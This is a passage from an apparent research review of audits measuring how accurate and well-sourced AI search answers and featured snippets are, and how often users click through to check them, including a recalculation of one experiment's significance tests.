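Google Assistant is the most useful by this measure, but a person who believed every answer would pick up the fewest falsehoods from Siri. A single accuracy score doesn't show this difference. Studies also differ in how they treat unanswered questions. *Evaluating Smart Assistant Responses for Accuracy and Misinformation Regarding Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* excluded them from its analysis, which removed Google Assistant from the results because it had not answered any questions. Google's practice of withholding some overviews has a similar effect on audits of AI search. If the company withheld every overview that its systems rated as uncertain, the error rate of the rest would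 fall without any improvement in the model.

Partly wrong answers also make error rates harder to measure. SimpleQA avoids this problem by asking for one fact at a time, but most overviews make many claims. Xu and colleagues split the overviews they collected into 98,020 separate claims, about 13 per overview, and found that 4.1% of the claims conflicted with the pages Google cited. That rate doesn't determine how many overviews contain a conflicting claim. If these claims were scattered at random, about 42% of overviews would contain at least one. If they were concentrated in a few very bad overviews, the share could be as low as 4%.

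Graders can also disagree about what makes an answer acceptable. Agnoli and colleagues checked 861 overviews for general factual errors, and 93.4% passed. Some of the overviews that passed had a specific harmful claim to avoid, and 28% of these made such a claim. *Reliability of Commercial Voice Assistants’ Responses to Health-Related Questions* cites an earlier study in which Google Assistant often gave a web source with its answer, but Siri gave the most appropriate answers. In that study, an answer to a question about a dangerous situation counted as appropriate only if it told the user to get professional help and gave contact details. Journalists who graded chat assistants for the European Broadcasting Union looked for faulty sourcing as well as factual errors, so their failure rate cannot be compared with Oumi's.

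Even a perfectly accurate error rate would not show whether direct answers leave people better or worse informed. As The Decoder notes, Oumi did not test whether users would have done better with ordinary search results. Lurie and Mulligan come closer to a fair comparison because they judged snippets and links by the same test. For most other subjects, it is unclear what people would have read instead. The ordinary results that Kasianenko and colleagues collected for believers' searches included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the conspiracy theories, so skipping the overview would not have protected anyone from those claims.

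Sometimes a search result below the overview is more accurate. When a Toronto data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the answer in the overview was that there were no credible reports of his death, but a Daily Mail headline about the death appeared just below. In other cases, finding the right answer takes more effort than most people would make. To correct the overview about Yo-Yo Ma, a user would have had to open the Hall of Fame's website and look for his name in a list of 165.

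## Audits of whether the cited sources support the answer

The incorrect AI Overview about Yo-Yo Ma linked to the page that disproved it, so a reader who opened the link could have caught the mistake. Many citations are less helpful. An assistant may show no source, link to the wrong page or one that does not exist, or link to a relevant page that does not support the claim beside it.

Google copies a featured snippet from its source, so the two always match, but the passage can still mislead out of context, as the one about onions did. A language model writes its own sentences, which the linked page may not support, so an auditor has to open the page and compare.

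### Facts with no source

Knowledge panels routinely show single facts without a source. Ford and Graham's *Provenance, Power and Place* (2016) traces statements about Jerusalem from Wikipedia through databases to Google's results. Wikipedia's editors debate the city's status in public and cite sources, but readers who see a statement in a panel can't see the debate or the sources there.

Wikipedia also supplies many of the ordinary results around the panel. Vincent, Johnson and colleagues (2019) found in *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines* that Wikipedia appeared on more than 80% of Google's results pages for some types of query. A user who checks an unsourced fact in the panel against the Wikipedia link beside it may therefore be consulting the same source twice. When vandals added Nazism to the ideologies listed in the California Republican Party's Wikipedia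 article in 2018, the panel and the article would have matched until an editor repaired the article.

AI Overviews sometimes lack sources too. Agnoli and colleagues collected 3,481 overviews on health questions and found that 327 (9%) had no sources. The share was 17.6% for high-risk questions, such as those about emergencies, and 6.4% for low-risk ones. Question length may explain part of the difference, since the questions that produced unsourced overviews were almost twice as long on average as the others.

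### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, introduced two measures of how well citations support an answer:

**citation recall = sentences whose citations fully support them ÷ all sentences that make a claim about the world**

**citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations**

Suppose a chat assistant answers a question about Halley's Comet in four sentences:

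| Sentence | Pages cited | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Halley's Comet passes the Sun about every 76 years. | A and B | Both pages say so |
| It last did so in 1986. | A | The page says so |
| It will return in 2061. | C | None: the page is about another comet |
| Its nucleus is about 15 km long. | None | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so citation precision is 75%. Recall measures how much of an answer readers can confirm by opening the links, and precision measures how often a link supports the sentence it is attached to. Neither measures whether the answer is true. All four sentences about the comet are correct, even though two lack full support. An audit needs both figures because a system could raise its recall by citing dozens of pages for every sentence, or its precision by citing a page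 only when it had copied the text.

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Paid annotators compared the responses with the cited pages and rated how useful each response seemed on a five-point scale. On average, 51.5% of the sentences in the responses were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

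| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Of the four engines, Bing Chat had the most precise citations but seemed the least useful, and the reverse was true of YouChat. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because Bing Chat stayed closer to the wording of its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, which its sources fully supported but which didn't answer the question. Four engines are too few to establish a general trade-off, and their usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points. Still, the apparent helpfulness of YouChat's responses gave no sign that its citations were poor.

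Liu and colleagues used a strict standard for recall. They required a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", so some of the unsupported sentences were claims that few readers would want to check.

### Newer measurements

The results of more recent audits vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search engines and deep-research agents, which gather many pages before writing a long report. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.

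Xu and colleagues checked claims in AI Overviews and found that the cited pages supported 89% of them. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve. Agnoli and colleagues found much less support on health questions. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation, and that a further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. If these count as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues would count them, the share with support falls to roughly 40%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

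The difference in subject probably explains some of the gap between the two audits. Xu and colleagues used trending searches on topics such as sport, where a page is likely to state a score or a date outright. The health questions were long and detailed, and a model answering them has to combine advice from several pages or fill gaps between them.

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a source had little to do with whether it supported the claim. Choosing better websites would therefore not be enough to fix unsupported citations, because a model can misreport a medical journal too.

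### More correct answers, less support

Oumi's test of AI Overviews, which found that accuracy improved between October 2025 and February 2026, also found that support got worse. The New York Times article reprinted in The Star reported that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), shows that these figures come from only 158 questions, for which the company could reliably compare the two versions. They are also shares of all the overviews, not just the correct ones:

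| Share of 158 overviews | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Among the correct answers, the share without full support rose from about 42% to about 60%. Because there were so few questions, the true size of the 19-point rise in the table could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 points, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. In a larger February sample of 1,609 questions, 57% of the correct answers lacked full support.

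Accuracy and support can move in opposite directions because Oumi judged them on different parts of the overview. It counted an overview as correct if the requested fact was right, but as fully supported only if the cited pages backed every claim, including details the question had not asked for. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being supported, 51% of overviews with three claims would be fully supported, but only 33% of those with five. A new model that found the right date more often but added two details would then score higher on accuracy and lower on support. It is unclear whether overviews grew longer between the two tests.

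A model may also answer from its training and cite a page that only covers the general topic. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) quotes Google as saying that its models identify more supporting pages while generating a response. Some links may therefore have been added to support sentences the model would have written anyway.

Oumi may have missed some support because Google often links to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi compared the overview with only that passage. Xu and colleagues collected the full text of the cited pages, which may be one reason they found support for 89% of claims and Oumi for only 67%. Oumi's method is closer to the experience of a reader who follows the link and does not find the fact in the highlighted passage.

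Google objected that the study "uses one AI to grade another" (The Deep View, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). Oumi judged support with HallOumi++, its own unreleased model. Webb reports that a hand check of 25 accurate overviews found very few mistakes in the model's judgments. Agnoli and colleagues got less reassuring results from the public version, HallOumi, which agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, it found no support where the humans did, and the researchers corrected their estimate for this. If the newer model is also too strict, Oumi has overstated the lack of support. That strictness would not easily explain the rise, though, because the same model graded both sets of overviews.

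### Naming the source of a quotation

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and took an excerpt from each article. They gave all 200 excerpts to eight tools, 1,600 queries in total, and asked only for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

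The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 produced 154 links that led to error pages, sometimes when it had identified the article correctly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered.

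Some tools linked to copies of an article on sites such as Yahoo News. When the copy is faithful, the publisher loses the visit but a reader can check a quotation just as well, whereas a link to an error page is useless to both.

The researchers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, so Google could not have failed, and the results do not show that ordinary search is better at this task in general. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A tool might then have had no way to find the article, although it could still have reported that it could not find it instead of guessing.

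CJR acknowledges that the task may not reflect how people normally use these tools, and that repeating the queries would probably produce different responses. The second limitation is common. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that the main studies of citation accuracy do not examine whether a system cites the same sources when someone repeats a query. OpenAI and Microsoft replied to the Tow Center without addressing its specific findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve its citations. All the companies have since replaced the models behind these tools, so the error rates describe the tools only as they were in early 2025.

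### Answers to news questions

One of the largest international studies of how chat assistants answer news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 responses in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written them.

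The audit found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31%. These included missing sources, false statements about where information came from, and pages that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotations, affected 20%.

Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Excluding Gemini lowers the overall rate from 31% to 18%. Gemini gave no direct link to any source in 42% of its responses. It also tended to use phrases such as "according to" a broadcaster while linking to another organisation or to nothing.

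The wording of the prompts may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing problems. Each broadcaster began its questions with an instruction to use its own material where possible, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to matching material. Most people don't begin their questions this way, so Gemini's sourcing may be less of a problem in everyday use.

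Gemini had the worst sourcing of the four assistants but the lowest rate of significant factual problems, excluding misquotations. Journalists found such problems in 14% of its responses, compared with 20% for ChatGPT, which had the highest rate.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make a response look well researched but do not support it. When Perplexity answered a question from the Belgian broadcaster VRT about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three. The others included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012. A month after Pope Francis died, Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was, and it named Francis. One of the two links it gave was to the Wikipedia article about Yle.

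An answer can also mislead when its source supports it. Perplexity told Radio France that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostility, without mentioning that the claim came from a satirical column. Such an answer would pass a test of citation recall. Google's advice to put glue on pizza was also faithful to its source, which was a joke.

The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because they want AI companies to link to them more prominently and are pressing regulators to act. Their journalists also judged how the assistants treated their own employers' work. Hiding the assistants' names guards against favouring one over another, but not against judging all four too harshly. However, the journalists knew the material well, and project teams checked the evidence for every problem rated as significant.

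The BBC's results suggest some improvement. The share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% in a similar BBC test in December 2024 to 37% in the later round. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and later changed the questions. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

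### What a reader gains by checking

A citation is more useful as a place to start reading than as evidence that the answer is right. If the cited page clearly states the claim, the reader can judge the source, and if it contradicts the claim, the reader has probably found an error. But the page may well do neither, in which case the reader learns little. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, cited pages failed to mention a claim more often than they contradicted it.

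An answer's lack of support from its cited sources is weak evidence that it is wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between the accuracy of an overview and how well its sources supported it. Oumi's February sample showed a modest relation, with sources supporting about 68% of the claims in correct overviews and about half in incorrect ones. Even in that sample, a reader who rejected every overview containing an unsupported claim would have rejected 842 of 1,472 correct answers to avoid at most 137 wrong ones.

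Most readers would do better to check only the fact they need, but the cited sources can fail to settle it. The overview that gave the wrong year for the opening of Bob Marley's museum cited three pages: a Facebook post by his daughter that did not mention the opening date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. Someone who opened all three would have had good reason to doubt the answer, but settling the question would have required a source that Google had not cited, such as the Jamaican newspaper that reported the opening the next day.

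## What click records and surveys show about checking

Few users would open all three pages about Bob Marley's museum. Researchers can estimate how few by looking at records of what people click after seeing an answer, or by asking people how much they trust such answers and how often they check them.

### Counting searches that end without a click

Search companies keep detailed logs of what happens on their results pages but publish little from them. Outside researchers mostly use browser panels, groups of people who let a company record the addresses of the pages they visit. A search is counted as leading to a click if the panel member goes from a Google results page to a page it links to, and as zero-click if they stop browsing or type in another search.

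In the latest figure for the United States, 68% of Google searches ended without a click from January to April 2026. It comes from SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), which uses a panel run by the data company Similarweb and depends on several assumptions. SparkToro, which sells audience-research tools, assumed that two thirds of searches happen on phones and treated a phone search as over after ten seconds of inactivity. If inactivity includes time spent reading, a person who read an AI Overview for 15 seconds and then opened a source may have been counted as not clicking. The panel leaves out Google's phone app, where SparkToro expects even fewer clicks.

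Estimates of the zero-click rate also depend on what counts as a click. SparkToro includes clicks on advertisements and on Google's own services, such as Maps and YouTube. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows* reports that only 232 clicks per 1,000 searches go to the open web, meaning websites outside Google's ecosystem. If each of those clicks came from a different search, counting only open-web clicks would raise the zero-click rate to about 77%.

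When a user searches again without clicking a result, the first search counts as zero-click, even if the user was rewording the question to check the answer. SparkToro found that between 2024 and 2026 the zero-click rate rose by 7.6 percentage points, and the share of searches leading to another search rose by 7.2. Much of the increase in zero-click searches may therefore have come from people who kept searching rather than people who read one answer and left.

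The share of Google searches that end without a click has risen over the long term, but the changes between individual estimates are unreliable. SparkToro puts the share at about 45% in 2016 and 49% in 2019. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* lists 64.8% for 2020 and 58.5% for 2024 from the company's earlier reports, though SparkToro now gives 60.5% for 2024. The apparent fall after 2020 may reflect differences between the data panels more than changes in user behavior, since SparkToro has used three data providers over the decade. SparkToro attributes the latest rise mainly to AI Overviews, but a total for all searches cannot separate their effect from other changes.

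### Good abandonment

A user who asks Google for the time in Tokyo can read the answer and leave, with no need to check it on a website. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for searches like this.

The three Google researchers sampled the company's search logs for the United States, Japan and China in autumn 2008. They chose queries after which the user clicked nothing and did not search again for 24 hours, and judged whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need. Such a page could have answered "1 USD in GBP", but not "how to ace an amazon phone interview". The share of these abandoned queries that passed the test ranged from 19% on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers included doubtful cases and assumed a perfect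 page. They then checked the pages Google had returned for the queries that passed, and found at least a possible answer for 56% of those on computers and 70% of those on phones.

Google had no featured snippets or AI Overviews in 2008, so good abandonment is probably more common now. The best recent evidence comes from a Microsoft study, *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), in which trained judges watched video recordings of search sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded. The judges rated 53% of the 1,895 abandoned queries as successes and 6.5% of the 5,009 clicked ones as failures. The researchers deliberately included extra hard-to-interpret sessions, so these percentages do not describe searches in general.

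Telling good abandonment from bad is difficult even with a search company's data. A long pause on a results page may mean that the user is reading the answer or that they cannot find it. Hwang and colleagues trained software to make this distinction using signals such as scrolling, reading time and reworded queries. On abandoned queries, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 68%, where guessing would give 50%.

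The judges could not ask users whether they were satisfied, and they did not grade the answers. They would probably have counted it as a success if a user read that Marley's home became a museum in 1987 and then closed the page.

A missing click is poor evidence of overtrust. The user may have given up, asked something with nothing to check, or compared the overview with a featured snippet on the same screen. A user who accepts an answer without checking it may also be right to do so if the system is usually reliable and a mistake would do little harm. Clicks are ambiguous too, because people also open pages to buy something or read further.

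### The Pew browsing study

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is the best-known study of what people do after seeing an AI summary. Pew examined the Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had installed software that recorded their browsing, then repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary. Of 68,879 unique searches, 12,593 (18%) produced one, and 58% of the participants had made at least one such search.

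The researchers then looked at what people did after each visit to a results page:

| Next action | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to another site | About 65% | About 69% |

People clicked an ordinary result about half as often when there was a summary, and they almost never opened the summary's own sources. But in most visits, people neither clicked a link nor ended their session. These visits would include someone who read a summary and then went straight to a familiar medical website to check it.

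Pew's method probably missed some clicks. Pew counted a click only if the next address matched a link it had collected in April, so a page that had dropped out of the results since March would look like an unrelated site. It also collected no more than three sources for each summary, although many summaries cited more. The true rate of clicks on sources could be two or three times the reported 1%, which would still be very low.

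The comparison does not show that summaries caused people to click less, because Google does not distribute them at random. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "facebook" wants a link and would be more likely to click than someone who asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is, even if Google had never introduced summaries. Earlier data on featured snippets have the same weakness. Epstein and colleagues cite an analysis of 112 million queries in which 19.6% of users clicked the first result when there was a snippet and 26% when there was not. They also saw fewer clicks in their own online experiments with a simulated search engine.

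A year later, Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed their data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using a statistical model that controlled for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. For short queries that were not questions, the odds of a click were still about half as high with a summary as without one. The researchers say they cannot make causal claims. Queries with the same length and form can call for very different amounts of reading, as "how tall is the Eiffel Tower" and "how safe is the ketogenic diet" do.

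### Hiding AI Overviews at random

A field experiment avoids this problem by removing the overviews for only some users. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group of 374 people, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group of 396 saw Google's normal pages. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

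Google produced an overview for about 42% of the searches. Of those searches, 72% ended without a click on an unpaid link to an outside website when users saw the overview, compared with 54% when the extension hid it. Users made 0.38 such clicks per search with the overview and 0.61 without it. When Google had no overview to show, the two groups behaved much alike, as expected if the extension was the only difference between them. Agarwal and Sen have since revised their estimates slightly, to 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches.

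These results suggest that overviews reduce clicks and that they caused most of the gap Pew found. Pew's participants clicked on a result or source on 15% of pages without a summary and 9% of pages with one, a drop of 40%. SparkToro's claim that overviews cut clicks by nearly 60% looks too high. But most zero-click searches with an overview would probably have ended without a click anyway, since the zero-click rate was 54% with the overview hidden, three quarters of the 72% rate with it shown.

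The lost clicks were not necessarily checks, because when the extension hid the overview, users often had to open a page to find an answer at all. The experiment shows that overviews replace some visits to websites, but not how many users would have opened a second source after reading an answer. Clicks on links inside the overviews come closer to checking, and they made up about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data.

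The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. Users made 0.32 clicks per search when an overview appeared there, compared with 0.60 when the extension removed it. Overviews lower down made no difference to clicks. However, Google chooses where an overview appears, so searches with one at the top may differ from searches with one lower down.

Hiding the overviews had no measurable effect on how satisfied people were with Google, how good they thought its information was or how easy they found it to use. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visitors away from publishers without improving the search experience. They did not test whether either group found more correct answers, and people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

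A third group of 295 people had all their searches redirected to AI Mode. About 70% of these searches ended without a click, compared with 60% of all searches in the control group. Many participants left this group early, and some installed other software to get around the redirection, so those who remained may have liked AI answers more than most people do. The result is weak evidence for the expectation that people open fewer sources in a conversation than on a results page.

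Desktop users recruited through a research website may also behave differently from people on phones. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), a study of Wikipedia, avoids this limitation but did not randomly assign readers to groups. It compared visits to English articles with visits to the same articles in other languages when overviews arrived in the United States. It too found that overviews reduced traffic, though something else that affected English readers at the same time could have contributed.

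### Stated trust

Trust in search engines was high before AI summaries existed. In a 2012 American survey, 73% of search engine users said that most or all of the information they found was accurate and trustworthy. Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues (2017) cite this figure in *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure*. In December 2013, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users to mark the advertisements and the ordinary results on screenshots of Google. Few could do so reliably, although 91% rated their own search skills as good or very good.

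In *Misplaced trust*, Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021) gave a similar test to 2,012 German users in early 2020 and also asked them whether Google was fair and its information correct. People who were worse at recognising advertisements were more likely to trust Google. This is some evidence that people trust Google partly because they don't know how a results page works, but the finding is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that teaching people about advertisements would make them more careful. Such teaching also wouldn't help them much with a wrong date in an AI Overview, because the error isn't labelled as an advertisement is.

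People say they are more cautious about AI summaries. In August 2025 Pew surveyed 5,153 American adults for *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Among those who had seen such summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, including only 6% who trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or none. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a survey of six countries, found that half of those who had seen AI answers in search trusted them. Many respondents described this trust as conditional, saying they took the answer as a first pass and would look further on subjects such as health or politics.

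People who use chatbots are much more likely to trust news from them than people who do not. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people across its markets trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Among chatbot users the figure is 44%, and among non-users it is 17%, so the overall average understates users' trust. Trust in news from search engines is 32%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. People may use chatbots because they already trust them, or they may come to trust them through use, and a single survey cannot separate the two.

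People can distrust the AI industry and still believe an AI's answer to a simple factual question. In a Pew survey from early 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, according to The Next Web. In what appears to be the same survey, 60% said they read AI search summaries (Digital Applied's *Pew 2026* (2026)).

### What people say and what they click

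About a third of people who had seen AI search answers told the Reuters Institute in 2025 that they consistently click through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Press Gazette reports that in the 2026 survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source. The same survey's lower figure of 4% is a share of all respondents, most of whom do not get news from chatbots.

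These claims are hard to reconcile with Pew's browsing records. If a third of users opened a source on one in three of their visits, and nobody else ever did, sources would receive a click on 11% of visits. Pew recorded clicks on 1%. The samples differ and Pew missed some clicks, but these problems probably don't explain so large a gap. The Reuters Institute itself warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds responsible.

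Doubt does not seem to produce many clicks either. Forty-six percent of Americans have little or no trust in AI summaries. If they made the same share of the visits in Pew's browsing study, and all the recorded clicks, they would still have opened a page on only about one in five of their visits. Some of them may have skipped the summary and read the short descriptions under the ordinary links, which the records would not show.

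Agarwal and Sen have better evidence because they measured trust and clicks in the same people. Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5. In the control group, those who chose 4 or 5 made about 0.1 fewer clicks per search with an overview than those who chose a lower number, so stated trust has some connection with behaviour. But compared with hiding overviews, showing them reduced clicks by 0.19 per search among the less trusting participants and by 0.27 among the more trusting, and the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant. This suggests that the less trusting participants did not simply ignore the overviews, although some of the effect may be due to layout, since an overview pushes the links further down the page.

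A low rate of checking can still be sensible if people check the answers that matter most, such as one about a drug dose. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, the most common reason chatbot users gave for clicking through was wanting more detail, but they were more likely than search users to say they wanted to verify the news or learn more about its source.

Click records and surveys do not show whether the answers people left unchecked were wrong. Graders could look for errors in the summaries Pew collected, although Google may have shown users different text in March. Suppose 5% of summaries were wrong and users opened a source for 1% of all summaries. With that same click rate, users would check a fifth of the errors if they clicked only when an answer was wrong, but one error in a hundred if they clicked at random.

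## Experiments with answer boxes and knowledge panels

Several teams have run experiments with featured snippets, knowledge panels and a simulated voice assistant to find out whether people believe answers they don't check. Their results are the best evidence of how readily people accepted wrong answers before AI summaries were introduced.

### Four medical questions

In 2022, Bink and colleagues showed 96 people results pages about whether antioxidants help female subfertility, sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth, melatonin helps with jet lag, and traction helps lower back pain. According to Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment, the sealants and melatonin work but the antioxidants and traction don't. The researchers picked these questions because most of the 28 people in a pilot study were unsure of the answers.

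Each participant saw a different kind of search page for each question. One page had ten ordinary results and no snippet. The others had nine ordinary results below a snippet that was correct, was incorrect, or contradicted the answer the participant had just given. Counting the snippet, half the results on every page agreed with Cochrane, so an incorrect snippet appeared above five correct results and four incorrect ones. Participants could not open any of the results. They rated the credibility of each one, then answered the medical question again and rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

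| Page | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snippet | 69.8% | 65.6% | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Incorrect snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Contradicting snippet | 60.4% | 54.2% | 3.5 | 4.6 |

After seeing an incorrect snippet, two thirds of the participants gave the wrong answer, although most had been right a minute or two earlier. On average, participants shown an incorrect snippet were as confident as those shown a correct one, who were more than twice as likely to be right. Confidence also rose among participants who saw a results page without a snippet, although their accuracy did not improve. Reading a page of results seems to have made people more confident regardless of what they concluded, which is bad for calibration.

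Participants gave the snippets an average credibility of 7.8 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary result in first place. They rated the incorrect snippets as more credible (8.5) than the correct ones (6.8). This may be weak evidence of how people respond to falsehoods, because the experiment used only eight snippets, one correct and one incorrect for each question. The incorrect ones may have come from more respectable-looking websites or stated their answers more plainly.

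The snippet barely affected how accurately participants judged the credibility of individual results. Their ratings were correct about a third of the time on every kind of page. Participants could follow the snippet without thinking less of the ordinary results.

### Counting each answer once

The significance tests in the 2022 paper contain an error. Bink and colleagues compared the answers before and after with McNemar's test, which ignores everyone who stayed right or stayed wrong. It compares the number of people who moved from right to wrong (b) with the number who moved from wrong to right (c). If a page had no effect on accuracy, the two numbers should be similar. With a standard correction for small samples, the test statistic is:

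**chi-square = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)**

This statistic can never exceed the number of people in the comparison, because it is largest when everyone changes their answer in the same direction. The paper gives 225.73 for the incorrect snippet, but the comparison included only 96 people.

The likely explanation is that the analysis counted every answer ten times. Each participant rated ten results on each page, so a data file with one row per rating would repeat the participant's medical answer ten times. The published percentages and effect sizes imply that 33 people moved from right to wrong after an incorrect snippet and 4 moved the other way. Multiplying both numbers by ten gives (330 − 40 − 1)² ÷ 370 = 225.73, which is the published value. The three other published values also match exactly. The paper's test of how long people spent on each page has 3,840 observations, but 96 people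 who each saw four pages would provide only 384.

The last two columns of this table are a recalculation that counts each person once. They do not appear in the paper.

| Page | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Published chi-square | Recalculated chi-square | Recalculated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snippet | 14 | 10 | 6.34 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Correct snippet | 10 | 24 | 56.83 | 4.97 | 0.03 |
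| Incorrect snippet | 33 | 4 | 225.73 | 21.19 | below 0.0001 |
| Contradicting snippet | 29 | 23 | 6.69 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The main result stands, because a split of 33 to 4 would hardly ever occur by chance. The benefit of a correct snippet is still statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin than the paper suggests. The small drops in accuracy on the page without a snippet and after a contradicting snippet could easily be due to chance. The tests of confidence have the same fault, but the increases in confidence are large enough that they would almost certainly remain significant.

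When a snippet contradicted their initial answer, 52 of the 96 participants changed it, compared with 24 on the page without a snippet. Accuracy barely changed, though, because switches from right to wrong answers mostly cancelled out switches from wrong to right.

The same counts give a rough measure of how well participants told correct snippets from incorrect ones. In the incorrect and contradicting conditions, participants who started with the right answer saw a wrong snippet 118 times and switched to the wrong answer 62 times (53%). In the correct and contradicting conditions, participants who started with the wrong answer saw a right snippet 76 times and switched to the right answer 47 times (62%). Participants were therefore only slightly more likely to switch for a correct snippet than for an incorrect one, and the difference of nine percentage points could be due to chance. Some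 would have switched anyway, since 21% of those who started out right and 34% of those who started out wrong changed their answer on the page without a snippet.

Participants who were unsure beforehand changed about half of their answers, while confident participants changed about a quarter. The difference would still be significant if the published statistic were a tenth as large. When the snippet was incorrect, 80% of unsure participants ended up with the wrong answer, compared with 44% of confident ones.

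Despite these results, snippets could help people overall if enough of them were correct. If 90% were correct, about 71% of people would finish with the right answer, compared with 66% on the page without a snippet. Snippets would have to be correct 78% of the time to match that page. The threshold drops to 58% when the comparison uses changes in accuracy instead of final accuracy, because participants happened to know more beforehand about the questions they saw without a snippet.

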